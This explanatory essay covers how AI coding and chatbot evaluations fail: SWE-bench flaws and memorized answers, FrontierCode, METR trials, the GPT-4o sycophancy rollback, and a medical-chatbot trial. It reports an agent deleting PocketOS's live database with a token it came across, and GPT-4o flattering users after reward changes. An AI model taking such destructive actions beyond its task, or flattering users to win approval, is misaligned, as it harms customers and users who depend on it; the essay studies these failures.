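The model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. The benchmark software applies the change and runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set already pass and should still pass, which shows that the change has not broken anything they cover. The model gets credit for a problem only if every test passes.

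Some of the original problems were unfair because their descriptions were vague or their tests rejected good solutions. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to each problem, and kept 500. It released these as SWE-bench Verified, which *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes as a more reliable test of whether models can solve real-world software issues. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, describes the set as mostly simple bug fixes in well-known projects.

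Automatic tests are fast, cheap and consistent, but they check only the behavior somebody thought to test. A change can pass while duplicating an existing function, ignoring the project's conventions, or breaking a feature that no test covers. Maintainers care about these problems because they will have to maintain the code. SWE-bench scores therefore have a construct validity problem when used to measure useful software work.

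### Would a maintainer accept it?

METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the oldest from 2024 and the newest from September 2025. Nearly all the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

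METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so METR used this figure as a baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, for example, METR would report 50%.

Without this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 35 percentage points below the benchmark scores. With it, they were still 24 points below, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some changes were rejected for poor style or ignoring the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the reported problem, so the tests had passed changes that did not work. Code quality accounted for a larger share of rejections for Claude Opus 4 than for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

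The comparison disadvantaged the models by giving each only one attempt, whereas a human contributor whose change is rejected usually gets comments and tries again. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompting might fix many of the faults. The comparison also favored the models in one respect, because METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which many projects require with a new change. METR also found weak evidence that benchmark scores were rising faster than acceptance rates, but the trend was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only models that had been the best of their time.

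### Why OpenAI dropped two benchmarks

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other companies to do the same. It explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that many of the tests were faulty and that models had been trained on some of the problems.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a model that fixes the bug but names its function differently fails. Other tests covered features that were not in the description.

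About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If they were all impossible, a model could honestly score no more than about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the problem didn't state, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that introduced it. The model had evidently learned about the setting in training.

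OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models for memorized material, including one from Anthropic and one from Google. All three could reproduce at least some original fixes or details of problem descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the correct change when given only a problem's identification number. OpenAI had some incentive to retire this benchmark, because Anthropic's models had led on it for most of its history. But the evidence includes transcripts that others can check, and it also implicates OpenAI's own models.

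OpenAI's audit seems to conflict with a result from METR. METR's maintainers also reviewed a few changes that had failed the benchmark's tests, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change on only 1 of 27 issues. Both results can be right, because a test that would reject a good solution doesn't affect the result when the model has written a bad one, and maintainers are stricter than most tests. METR's sample was also small and came from only three projects.

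Unfair tests lower models' SWE-bench Verified scores, while memorized answers and lenient tests raise them. Nobody knows the net effect for a particular model, so a difference of a few points between two models could reflect any of these errors.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI audited this benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. An automated review confirmed by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and engineers counted 249 in a separate review.

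On the lower count, 72.6% of the tasks were sound. At least 7.7 points of the top score of 80.3% must therefore have come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests accept incomplete fixes. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

### FrontierCode

In 2026, Cognition, whose video had drawn much criticism, launched FrontierCode, one of the more demanding coding benchmarks. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes it as a test of whether a project's maintainer would merge a change. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

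FrontierCode's prompts are deliberately incomplete. Cognition contrasts them with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, that states how much faster the new program must run and lists the features it can leave out. *RealSWE* found that users seldom write prompts like that. A FrontierCode prompt might mention a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a related part. A good engineer would look for the bug there too, and the grading checks whether the agent does.

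Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grading combines hidden tests with maintainers' criteria, which cover style and the project's conventions as well as correct behavior. Maintainers write and weight the criteria for each task and mark some as blocking. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many criteria it meets.

Version 2.0, released on October 27, 2026, has harder tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. The eight models that Cognition compared scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1 and between 17.7% and 45.5% on version 2.0, so the new version distinguishes strong models from weak ones much better. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on both. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from 50.0% to 23.9% and from third place to sixth. There is no sign in these results that Cognition designed the new version to favor its own model,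 though it sells coding agents and so has an interest in how benchmarks rank them.

In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A change that clears every blocking criterion can still lose points on the others, so the share of its changes that cleared every blocking criterion must be at least 49.1%, and is probably higher. The score is therefore not necessarily the share that maintainers would merge.

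FrontierCode's standard may also be higher than the one real projects apply. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers had found subtle faults in the merged change. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human fixes they saw, so experienced programmers would probably lose points on FrontierCode too. Scores from human programmers working under the same conditions would make the 49.1% score much easier to interpret.

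### Do developers work faster?

Even a perfect measure of code quality would leave out the time people spend writing prompts, waiting, and checking results. METR measured this in a randomized controlled trial, published in July 2025 as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their projects for five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

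The developers expected AI to cut their time on tasks by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterward, they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The result is imprecise, with a plausible range from 2% to 39% longer, and it may not apply to people who know their code less well and so have more to gain from help. But it is still a strong reason not to rely on users' impressions. The slowdown surprised many experts because, as METR later noted, the best models of the time could already solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own.

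METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and new participants finished 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR believed the true benefit was larger because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, which the trial could not measure. METR judged that developers were likely getting more out of AI than in early 2025, and began redesigning the experiment.

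### Much longer tasks, and a deleted database

Agents now complete far larger tasks than they did in 2024. METR measures this by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on a new, harder set of tasks. By comparison, the feature that Devin could not write for Answer.AI took a person 90 minutes.

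Benchmarks now include longer tasks. In MirrorCode, a test in which agents write new versions of existing programs, Epoch AI allows up to seven days for each attempt. METR's 27-hour time horizon applies to tasks with checkable answers, and a model still fails half the tasks of that length. METR also found progress on tasks that are harder to score.

An agent that works longer without supervision has more opportunities to do damage. On April 24, 2026, an agent in Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

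The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It found that some credentials did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, that held the live data. It used an access token it had come across, which nobody at PocketOS had realized could delete the volume. One command wiped the data and its backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

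Crane also published what he called the agent's written confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be skeptical of details from the chatbot, because a model's explanation of its own behavior can be wrong. A log of the commands the agent ran is better evidence.

A coding benchmark is unlikely to reveal this kind of failure because it normally runs agents in a sealed container, with no customer data to lose and no forgotten access token for a live system.

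Crane blamed the systems around the model more than the model itself. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports his complaints that Railway let a single call delete a volume without confirmation, and that its tokens gave the agent access beyond the staging environment. Either a confirmation step or narrower token permissions could have stopped this deletion. The most basic missing safeguard was a backup stored elsewhere. The backups were on the same volume as the live data, so they would have been lost however the volume was deleted. PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand, and the data was eventually recovered.

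## The ChatGPT update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

A chatbot's harmful answer can be harder for a user to notice than a coding agent's deletion of a database, because the user may be pleased with the answer. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the new version flattered users and encouraged bad decisions.

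Researchers call this behavior sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as tailoring their answers to win human approval rather than to improve them. The result can be much worse than excessive compliments. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder described embracing hunger and dizziness and asked for affirmations celebrating this state, and ChatGPT wrote them.

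OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on May 2 with far more detail. Outsiders cannot check the internal results in either account, but in the second OpenAI admits several things that embarrass it, which makes that account more believable.

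### How ratings can teach a model to flatter

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. For each update, the company takes a model already trained on large amounts of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

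The April update combined several changes, some meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that training gives each answer the score

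(1 − *w*) × *P* + *w* × *U*,

where *P* is the primary signal, *U* is user approval, and *w* is the weight on approval. A user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer gets 0.80 on the primary signal and 0.60 for approval, and a flattering one gets 0.70 and 0.90.

| Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 30% | 0.74 | 0.76 |

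If the weight starts at 10% and two separate changes each add ten points, the honest answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher after both. Training then repeatedly reinforces flattery, so a small shift in the weights can change behavior a lot. OpenAI has not published its real weights, but its early assessment fits this pattern, with each change having looked beneficial on its own and the combination possibly having tipped the model into sycophancy.

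Approval ratings favor agreement partly because people often give them before they can tell whether an answer was good. Someone who asks whether to quit a job can rate the answer within seconds but may not learn for a year whether the advice was good. The ratings are still useful because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because people can give one to an answer that is correct or to one that they merely wanted to hear.

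### What OpenAI knew before the release

OpenAI's fixed test sets, which it calls offline evaluations, covered subjects such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. But a sycophantic model can also harm sincere users, for example by encouraging a reckless plan.

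None of the release tests specifically tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had discouraged it in its Model Spec and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not made that work part of its release process.

OpenAI's own experts also talked to the new model, in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". Some said its behavior felt slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. But the model had good scores, and users in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

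OpenAI could have looked into the testers' concerns without canceling the update. It could have asked them which answers bothered them and written a few dozen similar prompts. Nothing in its accounts suggests that the update was too urgent to wait for this. Still, the decision was harder to get right at the time than it is to criticize now. Experienced testers probably feel vaguely uneasy about many updates, and a company that stopped for every such feeling would release very little.

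### Why the A/B test missed the problem

In the A/B test, OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. With random assignment, a difference between the groups in any of these measures is good evidence that the update caused it.

The comparison covers only what the company records. If *Y* is approval, the test estimates

average *Y* with the new version − average *Y* with the old version.

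This formula does not include harm, so adding more users only makes the estimate of approval more precise. When users enjoy an answer that harms them, it counts as an improvement. OpenAI had also just trained the model on thumbs-up data, so a rise in thumbs-up ratings partly confirmed that the training had worked.

Average approval can hide harm even when the people harmed disapprove. Suppose an update raises approval by two percentage points among most users but seriously harms one user in 1,000. Even if every harmed user went from approving to disapproving, they would lower the average by only 0.1 points, and the company would still see a gain of about 1.9 points. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so one in 1,000 would be 500,000 people.

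Some harm also develops too slowly for a short test to detect. In its first account, OpenAI conceded that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

But many users disliked the flattery and complained within days. Perhaps they liked an occasional compliment but tired of constant ones, which ratings of single answers would not show. There is some experimental evidence that people dislike heavy flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to share. Before each decision, they talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or got no chatbot. They enjoyed the more sycophantic chatbot less than the ordinary one and found it less useful.

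An A/B test might therefore detect extreme flattery even if it doesn't measure harm. But the more sycophantic chatbot in this experiment was much more sycophantic than the models on the market. Smaller increases are harder to detect, and users in OpenAI's own test appeared to like the April version.

The weakness was in what OpenAI measured, and a randomized test with better measures could have revealed more. Trained reviewers could grade a sample of conversations from each group for sycophancy, or the company could ask users a month later whether they regretted following the advice. Both methods would cost more than counting clicks, and the follow-up survey would delay the release.

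### The rollback and OpenAI's promises

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It watched early use over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives along with a user's messages) to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday, April 28, it started returning all users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

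OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give hands-on testing more weight. It said it would block releases over problems such as hallucination, deception or personality, even if the A/B results looked good and the evidence of a problem was only qualitative. In some cases, volunteers would try new versions in an "alpha" phase before release. OpenAI had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, but it now promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

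The promise to act on qualitative evidence matters most, because doing so could have changed the decision in April. It is also the hardest promise for outsiders to check, since OpenAI decides how much doubt is enough to stop a release. In its first account, OpenAI said users would also be able to choose among several default personalities. This would help people who find flattery annoying, but it would do little for people who enjoy flattery and are harmed by it.

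### Sycophancy in newer models

Sycophancy did not end with the rollback. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, which gave 63% more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it. The researchers found no trend toward greater sycophancy over time, so companies do not seem to be competing to flatter users more.

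The ordinary chatbot's bias did less damage than most experts had predicted. Talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than using no chatbot did. The more sycophantic version had a weaker effect, but it did not leave people further apart than using no chatbot did. One explanation is that both versions supplied useful information and users took some bias into account. These were short chats about economic decisions, so they are weak evidence about what happens when a distressed person talks to a chatbot every day for months.

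*The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models, from 2.0 to 3.0. Sycophancy became less common, but its correlation with untruthfulness rose from 0.30 to 0.50. The paper interprets this as a sign that sycophancy, when it does occur, increasingly reduces truthfulness. That may be right, but a correlation measures how consistently the two occur together, not how much less truthful each sycophantic answer is. Prompts seeking ego validation had an average sycophancy score of 3.27, compared with 1.72 for unethical proposals.

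The same study found that whether a model refused or complied with a request left 71% of the variation in the severity of its sycophancy unexplained. Safety tests that only record refusals could miss most of the problem. The study also offers some support for quick fixes like the one OpenAI made that Sunday night, since a simple system-level guardrail reduced the average sycophancy score from 2.21 to 1.16.

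Results for a model may not hold for the product built on it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the same 1,000 prompts, both in the companies' chatbots and through their programming interfaces (APIs), and found different levels of sycophancy between the two. Researchers usually test through the API because it is easier to automate, but most of the public uses the chatbot.

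### Tests built from real conversations

The prompts in that study came from ELEPHANT, a benchmark that uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one test, the model receives the same conflict told from each side. If it tells both people that they did nothing wrong, it is agreeing with whoever asks. Nobody has to judge how much warmth is too much in this test. For the other measures, the study used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o as the judge.

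Forum posts are real requests for advice, but each is a single message to strangers. A company could test longer exchanges by sampling its own records of past conversations. It would remove identifying details, replay each conversation up to a chosen point, and let the new model write the next answer. Reviewers would compare that answer with the old model's. A random sample would contain each kind of request in roughly its true proportion, which benchmark designers otherwise have to guess. The company could then add more conversations about personal problems. OpenAI wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. Regular tests on recent conversations would have made this change easy to notice.

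Replayed conversations have a weakness too, because the user might have written different messages to a more flattering model. Conversations about illness or grief are also private, so outside researchers cannot easily repeat the test.

Simulated users solve part of this problem because they can react to the new model. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says that the company has developed evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health. Their usefulness depends on how closely the simulated users resemble people in distress, which a company could check by comparing them with real conversations. It could then use replayed conversations to test how a model responds to what real users write, and simulated ones to test how its replies affect the rest of the conversation.

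### Lawsuits over GPT-4o

Several lawsuits allege that GPT-4o's sycophancy contributed to deaths and mental illness. They concern the model in general, and not all of the alleged harms can be attributed to the April update. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025) reports on Adam Raine, who died at 16 after months of discussing suicide with ChatGPT. He died on April 11, two weeks before the update. His parents sued in August 2025, alleging that the chatbot had validated his suicidal thoughts and coached him on self-harm.

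The Raine case also points to a limit of the A/B test and the rollback. An A/B test compares a new version with the old one, so it can't show whether the old one is safe. The rollback returned users to an earlier GPT-4o, with whatever faults it already had.

Seven more lawsuits followed on November 6, 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the lawsuits allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated February 3, brought 12 cases together in one proceeding in San Francisco. The petition alleged that ChatGPT used "heightened sycophancy" to foster dependency and that OpenAI had released it without reasonable safety testing. OpenAI supported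 coordination, while Adam Raine's father opposed it.

The coordinated proceeding is still at an early stage. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group representing some of the plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits that it expected to join the others. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the total at 33 on December 1. As of early December, no court appears to have decided whether GPT-4o's design caused any of these injuries or deaths. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgment, saying that early filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

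On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. The states allege that the company misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). These cases cover much more than GPT-4o. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints, which share the same counsel, so the lawsuits should not count as eight independent investigations.

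OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. The lawsuits could still affect how much testing courts expect companies to do before releasing a chatbot.

### Should companies learn from real use?

AI companies often defend early release as iterative deployment, which means putting a system into use, learning from its failures and improving it step by step. Supporters argue that real use reveals problems no laboratory can foresee, and that gradual exposure gives society time to adapt. After the rollback, OpenAI wrote that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real use helps it spot subtle problems. Google had made a similar point about the millions of people trying its AI answers.

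The April case partly supports this. Within two days of the full release, OpenAI had recognized a problem that its tests had missed, and it could withdraw the update quickly. But a laboratory could have foreseen this failure. OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy, knew about the risk and had testers who noticed something odd, but it lacked a test for sycophancy.

OpenAI also released the update quickly, going from a small trial to all of ChatGPT's users in about two days. A pause at 1% of weekly users would have exposed about 5 million people, surely enough to produce complaints. But a slower release might not have prevented the mistake unless someone also read conversations or complaints, because the small trial had already produced encouraging numbers. Society also had little chance to adapt, because OpenAI had not announced the change.

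Critics object that users bear risks they never agreed to. A complaint described by Tech Justice Law accuses OpenAI of a strategy of releasing powerful products to the public and "learning from what happens". The group's founding director, Meetali Jain, says OpenAI treats the public "like guinea pigs". Both statements come from people suing the company, but the objection does not depend on the outcome of the lawsuits. Users did not know about the April update, so they could not decline it or be more careful. Some of the people most at risk, such as those with delusions, might not have recognized the danger even with a warning.

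The objection is strong when a company exposes people to a risk that it knows about and could easily have tested for, as OpenAI did in April. It does not require companies to foresee every harm before release. People also lose something when a useful product arrives late, and asking for consent to every small software change would soon become meaningless.

OpenAI promised an opt-in alpha phase, which would let people choose whether to take part. But the volunteers would probably be enthusiasts who know chatbots well, and OpenAI might learn little from them about the experience of someone who turns to ChatGPT in a crisis. A company would still need to test how its model responds to people in crisis before release, using simulated conversations and clinicians to judge the answers.

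## Health chatbots: exam scores and real users

People in crisis are a small share of those who bring medical questions to chatbots. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reported that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT for health information. Some want help with a bill or an insurance claim. Others have a symptom and need to decide whether to wait, see a doctor or call an ambulance.

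LLMs get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, which makes health chatbots look safer than they may be. Patients have to work out what to tell the chatbot and then decide what to do with its reply, and the exams don't test either step.

### A randomized trial with 1,298 people

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a randomized controlled trial that covered both of these steps. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether a chatbot helps people recognize what might be wrong and choose the right kind of care. Andrew Bean, the lead author, also led the review of 445 benchmarks described in the first section.

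Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action in each. The underlying conditions ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario could indicate, and the researchers combined their lists into an answer key. Every scenario included irrelevant details, so participants had to pick out what mattered, as patients do.

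The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the web before answering. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each participant worked through one or two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses. Participants chose one of five options, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The conditions they named counted as correct if at least one was in the answer key.

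The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in less than 44.2%.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the control group named one in somewhat under half of cases. They were also more likely to name a serious condition that a doctor would want to rule out. No chatbot group differed significantly from the control group on the choice of care. Overall, participants chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate the urgency.

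The models caused part of the failure on choosing care, since they were right only 56.3% of the time without users. Llama 3 alone scored 48.8%, not significantly better than the people using it. But the models' ability cannot explain the result on naming conditions, where they scored above 90% alone. The scoring may have exaggerated the difference between the models alone and the people using them, because a model that lists many conditions has more chances of a match than a person who lists one or two. But the control group was scored the same way as the chatbot users and did better.

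Like the programmers in METR's trial, users did not seem to notice that AI had not helped them. Those who had used GPT-4o were readier than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends or family for medical questions.

### Where the information went missing

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows roughly where the correct answers disappeared.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user |
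|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the rate fell by 26 percentage points from the first column to the second, then by at least another 34 points from the conversation to the user's final answer. Command R+ did worst alone and best in conversation, although the margins of error in conversation overlap.

Incomplete descriptions explain much of the first drop. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model, but the other nine never did.

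The models also made mistakes. In two cases, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single unimportant term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line, although the study's participants lived in the UK.

In the most alarming example, two users described the subarachnoid hemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar words, including a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. The second user had also mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding. The researchers present the different advice as inconsistency, and it is, but GPT-4o should also have asked the first user whether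 the headache came on suddenly, as a doctor would have.

The second drop happened when users chose among the model's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were in the answer key. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. This is unsurprising, because someone who could reliably tell which suggestions were right would have needed the chatbot much less.

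Medical training may not solve the problem either. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors using an LLM made only slightly better diagnoses than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the LLM alone.

### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict this

The researchers checked whether cheaper tests would have revealed the problem. They gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions as their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a widely used benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly passed, and their exam scores were higher than their users' scores on naming conditions for all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and on choosing care for 26. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

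The model's exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' scores. The exam scores were therefore not only inflated but also of little help to a company trying to find which conditions its chatbot handled badly. MedQA tests whether a model can answer correctly once it has the facts, whereas most of the losses in the trial came from getting facts to the model and answers back to the user.

Simulated patients did much better than real participants on both measures, although they seem to be a better test than exam questions because they have to hold a conversation. Bean and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and let it consult each of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right care in 57.3%.

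The simulated patients also failed to show which scenarios people would find hard. When they did 10 points better at choosing care in one scenario than in another, real users did only 2 or 3 points better on average. Their scores for naming conditions had no relationship to real users' scores. One reason is that the simulated patients were all the same model and behaved alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten of them chose the right care or none did. Real users differ in what they notice, what they leave out and how much they trust a chatbot. One participant deliberately withheld information to test the chatbot's suggestions, and another explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

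The trial's simulator was a 2024 model given a short instruction. Newer simulators, such as those in OpenAI's mental health tests, may imitate people much better. Companies could check this by giving the same scenarios to simulated and real users, as Bean and colleagues did.

### Newer models and a different control group

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and models have improved a lot since then. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit. A newer model could reduce the first loss by asking better questions and the second by giving a single clear recommendation.

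Newer results often come from models tested alone. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* put questions about breathing problems to three models and measured under-triage, which means recommending less urgent care than a patient needs. On high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. These rates are fairly low, at least for ChatGPT-5.5, but no patient had to describe the symptoms or act on the advice. The models in Bean's trial also did much better when tested without users.

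A repeat of the trial today would also have a different control group. When participants used search engines in 2024, AI summaries were in limited use. In one large test since then, Google showed them for nearly all health questions, and some contained errors. Searching the web is no longer clearly separate from asking an AI, so a new trial might need one control group with AI summaries and one without.

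The participants were also acting, for £2.25 each, and were not in pain or afraid. A person with real symptoms can report new ones and has more reason to ask a second question, but may also panic or play down the danger, so it is hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse. The scenarios mostly covered common conditions, so the results may not hold for rare diseases, where a search engine is probably less helpful.

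### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

On January 7, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate part of ChatGPT that can connect to a user's health data and apps. Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes the company as saying that it "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". But OpenAI had also said it could recommend how urgently a user should follow up with a clinician, and people with symptoms were bound to ask it for that advice.

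Doctors at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and their colleagues began testing ChatGPT Health two days later. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The figure spread widely, partly because the product seemed to have a very large audience. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (Mount Sinai, 2026) said it had about 40 million users a day. That appears to be the figure for health questions in ChatGPT as a whole, which Axios had reported before ChatGPT Health came out. ChatGPT Health itself was open only to a limited group.

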